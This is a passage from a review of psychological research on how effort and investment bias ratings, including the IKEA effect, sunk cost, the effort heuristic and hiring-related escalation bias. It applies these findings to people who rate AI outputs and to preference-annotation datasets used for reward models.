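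Marsh and colleagues registered their sample size and main analyses in advance, which made it harder to find an effect by trying one analysis after another. This gives their result more weight than its size alone would, but their evidence is about young children and toys. For adults, they cite a 2017 study by Sarstedt and colleagues that tested the same idea with different materials. People who made a loom bracelet valued it more, and part of the difference was associated with stronger feelings of ownership. Those feelings may have led people to value the bracelet more, but people may also feel more attached to a bracelet because they think it turned out well.

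### The pooled evidence

*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined 45 experiments on how people valued things they had assembled or designed. On average, makers valued the things 0.57 standard deviations more than non-makers did. If valuations follow a bell curve, the average maker values the thing more than about 72 percent of non-makers do. However, the results were lopsided in a way that suggests researchers had left small studies with weak effects unpublished. A standard correction for this reduced the average effect to 0.38 (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.51), which would put the average maker above about 65 percent of non-makers. Such corrections are rough, because small studies can have larger effects for other reasons, but 0.38 is the safer figure to use.

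The size of the effect varied across experiments more than chance would explain, but most of the obvious factors Pelled checked made little difference. The effect was about as large for things people could customize as for things they couldn't (0.58 against 0.56), and for useful products as for enjoyable ones (0.56 against 0.60). It was 0.34 for 3D-printed items, where the maker often did little more than press a button, and 0.61 for everything else. Only seven experiments used 3D printing, and the difference was not statistically significant.

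Pelled did find a difference when she combined two features. For physical things, the effect was larger without customization (0.75) than with it (0.44). For digital things, it was larger with customization (0.63) than without it (0.29). This pattern may not hold up, because it comes from subgroups of a mixed collection of experiments and Pelled had expected the largest effect for customizable physical things. If it does hold, it would suggest a fairly large effect for an AI image that someone has described in detail, since such an image is digital and customized.

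Ownership explained the effect better in this analysis than in the study of children. Thirteen experiments measured how strongly people felt that the thing was theirs, and those feelings accounted for 44 percent of the variation in the effect on value. Pelled suggests that effort may only be a way of producing a sense of ownership, in which case many studies of the IKEA effect are really studies of the endowment effect. She found no such relation for people's views of their own competence, but only four experiments had measured them. The experiments differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't settle the matter.

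Nearly all of this research concerns objects, whereas most raters of AI outputs read text. In three further experiments, Pelled tested whether the effect extends to persuasive health messages. In the first two, some people assembled a message about flossing or sunscreen, and others only read it. The third put the message on a mock health website, used an easy and a hard version of the assembly task, and let some people choose how the page looked. Assembling a text could make people value it more by making it feel like their own, as with furniture. But it also interrupts reading, and people tend to like and believe a text more when it reads smoothly.

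Older research on persuasion suggests that producing an argument can make people agree with it. Pelled describes a 1954 experiment by Janis and King in which people who improvised a speech for a position moved further toward that position than people who listened to one. But people can agree with a speech without thinking it is good. A closer parallel is the experiment by Jiga-Boy and colleagues, in which students overrated advertising slogans they had labored over, though those students had written every word themselves, while people who prompt an AI model contribute only the request.

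### An art competition for AI images

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, compared people's ratings of their own AI images with other people's ratings of the same images. They held an online art competition using DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, and analyzed the responses of 432 people in three groups:

- 95 creators wrote prompts for a portrait, a landscape or an abstract image, generated as many versions as they liked, chose one to enter, and rated it.
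- 169 rivals did the same, and then also rated images by four of the creators.
- 168 uninvested raters made nothing and only rated images by four of the creators.

Creators and rivals were both invested raters. Everyone earned $3.50, and the creators of the ten highest-rated images also won $25 each and a place in an online gallery. People who rated a creator's image could see the prompts, every version the creator had generated, and how long the work had taken.

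The key question asked for a score from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good). The averages were:

| Who rated what | Average score |
|---|---|
| Creators, their own image | 8.19 |
| Rivals, their own image | 8.01 |
| Rivals, a creator's image | 6.45 |
| Uninvested raters, a creator's image | 6.20 |

Creators scored their images 1.99 points higher than uninvested raters did, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. Both groups rated the same images, so differences between the images can't explain the gap. People also gave slightly lower scores as they rated more images, but the gap was still 1.85 points after Lima and colleagues adjusted for this.

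Rivals scored the creators' images only 0.24 points higher than uninvested raters did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Making a picture with the same tool doesn't seem to have much effect on how people score someone else's picture. However, the experiment could have missed a difference of half a point. Rivals also had a reason to mark down the competition, while having used the tool may have made them more appreciative, and these two influences may have offset each other.

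Answers to the other questions show some sign of that appreciation. On seven-point scales, rivals rated the creators' creativity 0.47 points higher and their skill 0.49 points higher than uninvested raters did. Lima and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the rivals were competing for the same prizes. People who have tried to get a good picture out of an image generator may have a better idea of what it takes.

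Creators rated their own creativity 0.90 points higher than uninvested raters did. Rivals' ratings were also 0.47 points above those of uninvested raters, so about half of the creators' gap could come from having used the tool, regardless of who made the picture. For the overall score, that share is only about an eighth, so nearly all of the inflation in that score was specific to people's own images.

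### Prize money, taste and effort

Creators had a reason to inflate their scores because the scores decided who won, and Lima and colleagues emphasize this incentive. When they asked who should have the right to display or copy the images, with no money at stake, creators did not favor themselves.

The incentive was weak, however. There were 264 entries for ten prizes of $25, so the average entry was worth less than a dollar. About 13 other people scored each image, and if the organizers took a simple average, a creator who added two points to their own score would have raised the image's final score by about 0.14. Few people would have worked this out, and someone who wants to win may give themselves a ten without thinking about it. But participants could also have improved their chances by scoring other people's images low, and there is no sign that they did. Lima and colleagues suggest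 that participants may not have understood the incentive, or that they felt worse about lowering other people's scores than about raising their own.

Taste is another explanation, and it doesn't involve money. The creators decided what to ask for, then chose the version they liked best. Someone who loves misty forests will ask for a misty forest, and will probably like the result more than a stranger does. Norton and colleagues used plain boxes to avoid this. Lima and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people enter the competition with an image that the researchers generated. These people would still want to win, but they wouldn't have made the image or chosen its subject.

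The evidence that effort causes the gap is fairly weak. Creators and rivals took an average of 5.9 minutes to generate and choose an image, and 90 of the 264 generated only one, so a gap of nearly two points doesn't seem to require much effort.

Lima and colleagues did check whether the number of images and the time spent were related to the score. Neither had a significant relation to it. Longer prompts went with higher scores, by roughly 0.3 points for every hundred extra characters. But these results combine the scores of makers and outsiders, so they don't show whether people who worked harder overrated their images more. To find that out, one would need a model such as:

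score = baseline + a × own + b × images + c × (own × images)

"Own" is 1 when people rate their own image and 0 when they rate someone else's, and "images" is the number of versions generated. b shows whether images that took more attempts scored higher with everyone, perhaps because they were better. c shows whether the gap between makers and outsiders grew with the number of attempts, as effort justification predicts. The published analysis includes a and b but not c. Lima and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could estimate c. But effort might not explain a larger gap, because people who generated more versions may have cared more about the competition to begin with.

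*The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI* (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024) reports an online experiment on creating images with AI, with 174 participants in Germany. Participants valued the images more when the process had involved more human effort. Mehler and colleagues take this as evidence of the IKEA effect. But extra work on an AI image usually gives people more control over it, so participants may have ended up with images that suited them better.

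The answers about authorship complicate the ownership explanation. Lima and colleagues asked how far the person who prompted the model was an author of the image. Creators were neutral on average about their own authorship, while rivals gave them 0.85 points more credit on a seven-point scale. Rivals also gave other people more credit than they gave themselves. So the people who scored an image most generously were the most hesitant to call themselves its author. Lima and colleagues think creators may have wanted to avoid blame, for instance if the image turned out to copy someone's work. People may also feel that a picture is theirs without claiming to have authored it, as they might with a photograph a passerby took of them.

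### AI-assisted work compared with one's own

Although people overrate their AI images compared with how outsiders rate them, they seem to think less of these works than of what they make alone. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked people to recall one creative work they had made by themselves and another they had made with AI, and to rate both. In their second study, which they preregistered, 250 people in Britain gave these average ratings on seven-point scales:

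| | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the maker's love | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Uniqueness | 5.42 | 4.21 |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Creativity | 5.36 | 4.48 |

People also felt less authentic when making the AI-assisted work, and less connected to it. They had put less work into these pieces and valued them less, which is roughly what the IKEA effect would predict if an AI model did most of the making.

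Carson and colleagues tested whether the differences remained after adjusting statistically for how much effort people thought they had put in, and concluded that effort justification did not explain their findings. In a separate analysis of why people felt less authentic, effort made a small contribution, but the belief that the work contained less of their love mattered considerably more.

How well this adjustment works depends on how accurately effort was measured. People rated effort from memory, on items such as whether the work was time-intensive. If those ratings are imprecise, some of the influence of effort remains after the adjustment. People who feel proud of a work may also remember it as harder than it was.

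Another problem with the quality comparison is that each person rated two different works. Most people probably used AI for different purposes than when they wrote a song or painted a picture by hand, and the AI-assisted work may really have been worse. Nobody else judged either work. The gap in rated quality was also modest, at under half a point. So Carson and colleagues' results are reasonably good evidence that people feel more distant from what they make with AI, but much weaker evidence about whether they misjudge its quality.

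These results are compatible with those of Lima and colleagues, because the comparisons are different. Someone might give their AI image an 8 when strangers give it a 6, and still think their watercolors are better. But if AI weakens the bond between makers and their work, people may overrate their work less when the model contributes more.

### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Many people who rate AI answers are chatbot users who contributed only the prompt, which is the least someone can do toward making an AI output. Annotators who converse with a model and choose between its replies as they go are in a similar position. None of the experiments described here asked people to rate answers to their own questions, so any conclusion about these raters is an inference.

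The evidence on minimal contributions is mixed. Many of the people in the art competition had generated only one or two images and still overrated them considerably, but they had also chosen the subject and hoped to win a prize. The 3D printing experiments required about as much work as sending a prompt, and the confidence interval for their average effect of 0.34 just included zero. The shoe experiments suggest that people need to believe they made a thing to overrate it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to unblock a sink surely doesn't believe they made the answer, and will judge it as a customer would, by whether it unblocks the sink.

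Other users contribute much more. A user might supply the characters and plot of a short story, or go through fifteen rounds of corrections to a cover letter. By the end, they may have written more words than the model's final answer contains and made most of the decisions in it. Such a user would probably feel more attached to the result than a stranger would. If the IKEA effect applies to AI text at all, it probably depends on how much the user contributed to the answer, and a count of prompts or minutes would measure that poorly.

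Such a user may also score the answer higher than a stranger would because they know what they meant by an ambiguous request, or who will read the letter. This was less of a concern in the art competition, where the only question was how good the picture was.

The harm from the IKEA effect depends on how developers use the ratings. If all users rate answers to their own prompts, and two models receive similar prompts, the effect should inflate both models' scores by about the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. It is a bigger problem when someone compares users' scores for one model with outsiders' scores for another. As with effort justification, choices between two replies are less affected, because the user wrote the prompt for both.

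The exception is when one reply keeps more of the user's own work. Suppose a user asks for improvements to a wedding speech they have drafted. One reply corrects the spelling and leaves the jokes alone, while the other replaces the jokes with funnier ones. The user may prefer the first because they overrate their own jokes, or because they know the funnier ones would embarrass the groom. The recorded choice is the same either way. If users often choose such replies because they overrate their own work, a reward model trained on these choices will give higher scores to replies that leave drafts mostly unchanged, even when the drafts needed more work.

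## Sunk cost and the effort heuristic: two effects often confused with effort justification

A user who has spent an hour correcting a cover letter with a chatbot may ask for another correction even after deciding that the letter is bad and that starting again would be quicker. This is an example of the sunk cost effect, in which people continue or defend a course of action because of what they have already put into it. The effect concerns what people do next, and this user doesn't overrate the letter. The effort heuristic does concern quality, but people who use it judge a thing by how much work its producer seems to have put in, rather than by their own effort. Either effect can produce the same result as effort justification, such as a generous score at the end of a long session.

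### Continuing because of past costs

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski weekend in Michigan and then a $50 ticket for one in Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. Both trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and they couldn't sell or return either ticket. They had lost the $150 whichever trip they took, so they should have gone to Wisconsin, yet 33 of them chose Michigan. They didn't need to think better of Michigan to choose it, since the scenario already specified that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more.

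Arkes and Blumer think people do this to avoid seeming wasteful. In another of their questions, students had paid $3 for one frozen dinner and $5 for an identical one, and had to eat one and throw the other away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three studies from a later paper by Arkes on the same idea, and two replicated.

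Answers to hypothetical questions may not match what people do with their own money, so Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment at a university theater. They randomly charged season-ticket buyers the full price of $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

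This evidence is weaker than it looks. The analysis covered only 54 people in three groups and used one-tailed tests, which consider only differences in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, neither difference would have been significant. Oddly, a $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 one. *Tuition fees and sunk-cost effects* (Ketel, Linde and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar experiment with students who had signed up for extra tutorials. Overall, students who paid more did not attend more sessions or perform better. The results did fit a sunk cost effect among students whose answers to hypothetical questions had suggested they were prone to it.

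A more recent experiment involved work much like that of a paid rater. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had online workers count letters in blocks of Latin words to earn a lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning $10. The researchers then unexpectedly offered to swap it for a ticket with a 20 percent chance of the same prize. Of the 268 workers who had earned the worse ticket, 23 percent kept it, compared with 7 percent of the 197 people who had received it without doing any work.

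The 7 percent accounts for people who are reluctant to give up whatever they own or who misunderstand the offer, so the remaining difference of 16 percentage points may be due to the work. Fatigue could explain some of that difference, since people who are tired of counting letters may read a new offer less carefully. Still, this is better evidence than the theater experiment, and it suggests that a short, tedious task can produce the effect in a minority of people.

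Ronayne and colleagues also define the effect more exactly. Suppose someone has spent an amount r on option X, and this has no bearing on how good X or the alternative Y is. If C stands for the option the person chooses, they show the sunk cost effect when

C({X, Y}; r) = X, but C({X, Y}; 0) = Y

In words, they choose X after spending r but would have chosen Y if they had spent nothing. If they also believe that X is the better option, Ronayne and colleagues call this the sunk cost fallacy. Other researchers use different definitions. *Sunk Cost Predictions as Theory of Mind*, for example, includes overvaluing in its definition, which makes the effect much harder to distinguish from effort justification.

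Raters mostly spend time, whereas most studies of sunk cost concern money. *Sunk Study Time* (2025) points out this focus on money, though it cites two studies that found the effect for time as well. Soman reported in 2001 that time already spent influences people less than money already spent. Petrov, Song and colleagues tested this again in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023) and found mixed evidence.

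### From continuing to overrating

Arkes and Blumer also found a sign that sunk costs can alter people's opinions. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar can't detect. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the money needed to finish the plane. In another version, the company had spent nothing on the plane, which an employee had just suggested. There, 10 of 60 students would have gone ahead.

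Other students read the same two stories and estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41 percent when the company had already invested and 34 percent when it hadn't, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. So the sunk cost may have influenced what students believed as well as what they would do. But the higher estimate could also be reasonable, because a nearly finished plane may have better prospects than one that has only been suggested. Arkes and Blumer also couldn't tell whether optimism led students to continue or whether students became optimistic to justify continuing.

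They doubted that dissonance explains sunk cost decisions, because people who keep spending money on a failing project usually feel distressed about it and don't come to like it. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on the money being one's own. When the story described another company's plane, 37 of 58 students would still have finished it. A rater who takes over a half-finished item from a colleague may therefore also be reluctant to abandon it.

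### Rating a person one helped to hire

Supervisors who appraise someone they helped to hire are the closest workplace parallel to an invested rater. A poor appraisal would suggest that they chose the wrong person, so they have a reason to be generous. Researchers call the resulting distortion escalation bias. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes two early studies of it. In 1982, Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman had people play the vice president of a retail company. Some promoted one of three fictitious candidates to store manager, while others read that a predecessor had made the choice. Both groups then saw figures suggesting that the new manager was doing badly. People who had chosen the manager still recommended larger raises and forecast higher sales than those who had not.

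Schoorman followed this up in 1988 with real supervisors in a large public organization. Supervisors who had helped hire an employee and agreed with the decision gave higher ratings than supervisors who had taken no part. Those who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings, although this difference was smaller.

Effort justification does not easily explain the lower ratings. Supervisors who had opposed a hire had presumably read the same applications and sat through the same interviews as those who had supported it, so a need to justify that work should have raised their ratings too. A wish to defend one's original opinion explains both the higher and the lower ratings. However, there was no outside assessment of the employees' work, so the supervisors may have been right about both the people they had supported and the people they had opposed.

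Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem. Slaughter and Greguras (2008), in *Bias in Performance Ratings*, had 210 people choose between two candidates for a sales job. In a later session, each person rated the salesperson they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or a third whose application they had never seen. They rated the person they had chosen too generously but did not underrate the one they had rejected. Kramer and Maas (2020), in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias*, similarly found that people playing managers gave higher ratings to employees whose promotion they had recommended than to those they had advised against. The bias may also affect directors of real companies. Zorn, DeGhetto and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of hiring directors' choice-supportive bias*, gathered data from 73 directors and found a bias toward chief executives they had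 helped to hire.

Angelovski and colleagues compared managers' ratings with those of three experts who took no part in the experiment. People playing employees answered two questions about a business case. Each manager then rated the answers of an employee they had hired, one they had turned down, and one who had been working for them from the start. The experts rated the same answers. In all four versions of the experiment, managers' ratings were biased toward people they had hired or against people they had turned down. Financial incentives, or having to do the employees' task first, made managers harsher toward both groups, which reduced the inflated ratings but worsened the bias against people they had turned down.

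The employees also rated one another, and in three of the four versions they too favored whoever the manager had hired. A second opinion may therefore do little to correct a biased rating if the second rater knows what the first one chose.

None of these studies varied how hard people worked on the hiring decision, so they are evidence that commitment can bias ratings but provide little evidence about effort. Raters of AI can become committed quickly. A question writer who tells colleagues that no model will solve a problem has an opinion to defend, whether the problem took ten minutes or two days to write.

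### A flawed item after twenty minutes

Suppose an annotator is comparing two AI summaries of a long contract. After twenty minutes, they notice that the contract's last ten pages are missing from the file, so they can't tell which summary is more accurate. They can discard the item or submit a rating anyway. They can't get the twenty minutes back, so their choice should depend on whether the rating would be useful and what they would gain or lose from each option from now on.

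Submitting the rating isn't necessarily a sunk cost effect. If the company pays $6 for a rating and nothing for a discarded item, the annotator has a reason to submit, but they would have had the same reason if they had noticed the missing pages in the first minute. In Ronayne and colleagues' terms, X is submitting, Y is discarding and r is the twenty minutes. The annotator shows the effect only if they would have discarded the item at the start but submit it now. Even then, the change may not be due to sunk cost, because after reading both summaries closely, the annotator may know enough to give a useful rating despite the missing pages.

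If the annotator submits a rating that they know is close to a guess, they add noise to the preference data. If they convince themselves that the missing pages don't matter, the problem is worse, because they may report a guess as a confident judgment. That would resemble the students' higher estimate for the nearly finished plane. In either case, the annotator wouldn't favor one summary over the other unless they had a stake in it. They might have one if, for example, they decided after ten minutes that the first summary was better and now defend that opinion much as a supervisor defends a hire. All of this is inference, since none of the sunk cost or hiring experiments involved people rating AI outputs.

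### Judging by the producer's effort

Someone using the effort heuristic doesn't need to have done any work themselves. Kruger and colleagues (2004), in *The Effort Heuristic*, told people that a poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on a poem. Those who heard 18 hours thought the poem was better and would sell for more. In another experiment, people saw two paintings and learned that one had taken 4 hours and the other 26. They tended to prefer whichever painting had supposedly taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as everyone else. People also rated a piece of medieval armor higher if they believed the blacksmith had worked on it for 110 hours instead of 15. The hours mattered more when the picture of the armor was blurry, probably because people had less to go on.

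Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, again preferred the painting that had supposedly taken longer, but the replication did not support the original finding about the poem. A revised version of the poem experiment on another platform gave mixed results.

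The design may explain the difference. People who read the poem were given only one figure, and few people know whether 18 hours is a long time for a poem. Those who saw the paintings could compare two figures. The comparison makes effort easier to use as a clue to quality, though it may also reveal what the researchers are testing. If the design matters, annotators who choose between two responses may be more susceptible to the effort heuristic than graders who score one output at a time.

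People also don't always take effort as a good sign. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) found in two experiments that what people infer from a producer's effort is highly malleable. A long time spent on a painting might suggest either care or a lack of skill.

The most useful experiment for paid rating concerned feedback on a college's home page. Wu and Bailey (2016), in *Novices Who Focused or Experts Who Didn't*, recruited 2,700 online workers, each of whom rated one piece of feedback from 1 to 5. Just above the rating scale, most of them read that the person who gave the feedback had invested "minimal" or "significant" effort, had "minimal" or "significant" knowledge of design, or some combination of the two. Wu and Bailey assigned these descriptions at random, so they had nothing to do with who had actually written the feedback. The average ratings were:

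| Effort | Knowledge of design | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 3.49 |
| Minimal | Minimal | 2.74 |
| Minimal | Not mentioned | 2.89 |
| Not mentioned | Minimal | 2.99 |
| Significant | Minimal | 3.19 |
| Minimal | Significant | 3.27 |
| Significant | Not mentioned | 3.43 |
| Not mentioned | Significant | 3.48 |
| Significant | Significant | 3.53 |

Describing both the writer's effort and knowledge as minimal lowered the average rating by 21 percent. Describing only the effort as minimal lowered it by 17 percent, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Workers who read nothing about the writer gave the worst piece of feedback 2.55 and the best 4.12, so the one sentence about effort lowered ratings by more than a third of that gap. Favorable descriptions made almost no difference. Wu and Bailey suggest that people already assume a reasonable amount of effort and knowledge,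 so they learn nothing new from a favorable description.

The favorable descriptions didn't raise scores, which suggests that the workers didn't take the sentence as a hint about what score to give. The workers also saw the feedback before they read the sentence, so the sentence can't have influenced how carefully they first read the feedback.

Using effort as a clue to quality is often sensible. Wu and Bailey had three graduate students watch replays of people writing feedback, with every typed character replaced by an "x," and judge how hard each person was working. Their judgments correlated at 0.82 with other judges' ratings of the feedback's quality. Part of this correlation is probably due to length, since the replays showed how much people typed and the better feedback was usually much longer. A rater who knows how hard someone worked can make a fair guess at quality, but will probably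 misjudge it when the apparent effort is misleading, as it was for the 2,700 workers.

### A model's visible thinking time

Some chatbots show how long a model spent on a question before answering, or display some of its reasoning. Users might treat this as a sign of effort. None of the experiments described here varied a model's thinking time, so any prediction from them is an inference, and they support different predictions. If people assume a reasonable amount of effort by default, as Wu and Bailey suggest, a "2 seconds" label should lower their opinion of an answer more than a "3 minutes" label raises it. But people may assume that software makes hardly any effort, in which case three minutes would be more than they expected. Or they may not regard computation as effort at all. The study of AI images by Mehler and colleagues concerned human effort, so it doesn't show that people would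 credit a machine for working longer.

Thinking time can also be informative. A model may take longer because it is checking its answer, which may be a good reason to trust the answer more, or because the question is hard, which may be a good reason to trust it less. Displayed reasoning is even more informative, because a rater can check it for mistakes. A higher score for an answer with visible reasoning could therefore come from a better-informed judgment.

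To isolate the effort heuristic, researchers could show people identical answers labeled with randomly chosen thinking times, without showing any reasoning. They should also make everyone wait equally long, because someone who sits through a three-minute delay might give a higher score to justify the wait.

### Telling the four effects apart

A single red-teaming session could involve all four effects. A red-teamer may keep attacking because they have already spent an hour on it (sunk cost). They may overrate a weak reply because it was so hard to get (effort justification) or because they feel they helped to make it (the IKEA effect). A colleague who only reads the transcript has invested no effort in the attack, but may also overrate the reply because sixty turns of conversation look like hard work (the effort heuristic). The colleague's inflated score would narrow the gap between the two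 ratings, and a researcher comparing them might conclude that the red-teamer's effort hardly mattered.

The boundaries aren't perfectly sharp. The students who overrated their own slogans, in the experiment by Jiga-Boy and colleagues, may have applied the effort heuristic to themselves. Even so, each effect makes a prediction that could fail:

| Effect | Whose effort | When they spend it | What they or others judge | What would rule it out |
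|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort justification | The rater's | Before rating, to obtain the output | How good the output is | Raters whom researchers randomly assign an easy or a hard route to the same output score it equally |
| IKEA effect | The rater's | Before rating, while helping to make the output | How good their own creation is | Raters give the same output the same score whether or not they believe they helped to make it |
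| Sunk cost effect | Usually the rater's, including time and money | Before deciding whether to continue | Whether to continue, and sometimes the chance of success | Raters who find a flaw after one minute and after twenty are equally likely to discard the item |
| Effort heuristic | The producer's, whether a person or a model | Before the rater sees the output | How good the output is | Raters give the same output the same score whatever they hear about the producer's effort |

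## Preference annotators: does more effort go with different judgments?

Effort is easier to record in preference annotation than in most rating jobs, because annotators work on a screen and software can log their time. But annotators put this effort into judging the answers rather than obtaining them, so dissonance theory gives little reason to expect it to make either answer look better. If slower or more laborious judging still goes with different choices, the cause could be simpler, such as how hard the two answers are to compare.

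### How annotators read

The most detailed record is PreferRead, a dataset de Langis and colleagues built from the mouse movements of their 300 annotators. They excluded the longest tenth of the "helpful" part of Anthropic's preference data, drew 1,000 pairs of responses from the rest, and had three people judge each pair. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words in total. They counted a section (the prompt or one of the responses) as read if the annotator kept the mouse on it for at least a second, and as re-read if the annotator moved to another section and came back.

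Annotators re-read something in 54 percent of trials. They went back to the response they chose in 38.4 percent of trials, compared with 26.1 percent for the prompt and 25.4 percent for the rejected response. Of those who re-read anything, 74 percent finished on the response they chose. In about 18 percent of cases, they went back and forth between the two responses. They often skipped the later parts of a response, and they skipped more words of the rejected response (about 22 on average) than of the chosen one (about 16).

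De Langis and colleagues then compared pairs of annotators who chose the same response with pairs who chose different ones:

| | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

Annotators who disagreed read about 7 percent more slowly, which adds roughly six seconds over two responses of average length. They also moved between sections slightly more and were more likely to go back and forth between the responses, but re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed. These differences were statistically significant, while the difference in the share of words read was not. The tests probably overstate the significance somewhat, because they treat all pairs as independent even though each annotator belongs to two of the three pairs for an item.

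### Why slow readers disagree more

The simplest explanation is that some comparisons are hard. When two responses are about equally good, people take longer to choose and are also more likely to choose differently. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies to preference data. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the running total reaches a threshold on one side or the other. The side determines the choice, and the time taken to reach it is the response time. The evidence builds up at an average rate v, which stands for how much more the person values one option than the other. In the basic version, with thresholds at a and −a and a standard amount of noise:

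probability of choosing the preferred response = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The first formula gives the same S-shaped curve that developers use to fit reward models. If a and v are both 1, people pick the response they prefer 88 percent of the time and take 0.76 units of time on average. Two people with identical preferences then agree in 79 percent of cases. If v drops to 0.2 while a stays at 1, people pick the preferred response 60 percent of the time, take 0.99 units and agree in 52 percent of cases. So the harder comparison takes 30 percent longer and produces far more disagreement, even though effort does not influence judgment in the model.

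Some developers already rely on this relationship. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to estimate how strong a preference is, on the grounds that people choose faster when they have a clear favorite. In the retest study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people were so inconsistent about pairs where they had called one response "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on pairs rated "much better."

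In PreferRead, annotators re-read no more often when an automatic measure rated the two responses as similar in meaning. This is weak evidence against the explanation above, because similarity is a poor guide to difficulty. Two nearly identical answers about a medicine are easy to compare if one of them gets the dose wrong.

Effort might also change what annotators think. Someone who reads slowly may notice a mistake that a faster reader misses, or may overrate the response they read most thoroughly. Only the overrating would be effort justification, and it should favor whichever response took more reading. Annotators did read more of the responses they chose, but de Langis and colleagues think annotators often stopped reading a response once they had ruled it out, which would produce the same pattern.

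The extra reading may instead come after the decision. An annotator may settle on a response early and then return to it for reassurance, which would explain why so many finished on the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues interpret this return as a final check before submitting. Mouse movements look the same in both cases, although someone who is checking might still change their mind.

In the PreferRead results, re-reading went with agreement, so not every kind of extra effort makes judgments diverge. The comparison pools easy and hard items, so it can't separate any effect of effort from the effect of item difficulty. Researchers could partly address this with the published data by checking whether the annotator who disagreed with the other two on an item was also the slowest, though that person may have found the item harder. The data also don't show whether annotators re-read to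 justify a choice, because the software recorded when they submitted a choice, not when they decided.

### The match with the original labels

The people who had held the conversations had already labeled the response pairs. They had a small investment in the task because they had written the prompts, while the 300 new annotators had none. The new annotators chose the same response as the original ones 59 percent of the time. The disagreement in the other 41 percent doesn't by itself show that investment affected the original annotators' judgments.

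However, the new annotators, none of whom had written anything, agreed with one another in only about 62 or 63 percent of comparisons. Nearly all of the mismatch would therefore have occurred even if investment made no difference.

The remaining gap of three or four points could have many causes. The original annotators worked some years earlier, read ordinary text instead of blurred text, and knew what they had meant by their own questions. Each pair also has only one original label, so nobody can tell how often the original annotators would have agreed with one another. De Langis and colleagues use the 59 percent only to check the quality of their data, and note that Anthropic's researchers had reported 63 percent agreement with the original annotators.

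The match rate also wouldn't show what kind of response the original annotators favored, even if investment caused some of the mismatches. They had no obvious reason to favor either reply, since both continued the same conversation.

### Making annotators work harder

Experiments that change the task are better evidence than records of how people happened to work. In one of the largest, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) collected over 10,000 judgments of whether web pages were relevant to a search. In the standard version, workers only picked a rating on a four-point scale. In another version, they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version.

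The extra step improved the judgments. When Kutlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to relevant or not relevant, agreement between workers (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.61 in the standard version and 0.79 with the excerpts. The share of individual judgments that matched an expert's rose from 65 to 80 percent. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds on average with the excerpts and 27 without, though they took longer to get used to the version with excerpts.

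These workers judged web pages, not AI outputs, but the result suggests that extra work can make people more careful. Requiring an excerpt also discourages random clicking, because finding a believable excerpt for a random answer takes about as much effort as judging honestly. Careless workers may also have avoided the harder version, especially since both versions paid five cents, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay may have affected behavior. Effort justification would make ratings more generous. Accuracy doesn't measure generosity directly, but nearly half of the pages were irrelevant, so accuracy probably wouldn't have risen by 15 points if the extra work had made workers much more generous.

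In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked in two long AI answers, tick reasons for each mark, and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for choosing alone. The comparison measured only time, so it doesn't show whether marking passages changed anyone's choice. An extra 36 seconds after seven minutes of reading may also be too little to have much influence.

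The marking also directed people toward faults. Annotators marked 4.7 passages they disliked per answer and only 0.5 they liked. If this kind of work changes scores at all, it may well lower them, because it leads people to look for faults and find them.

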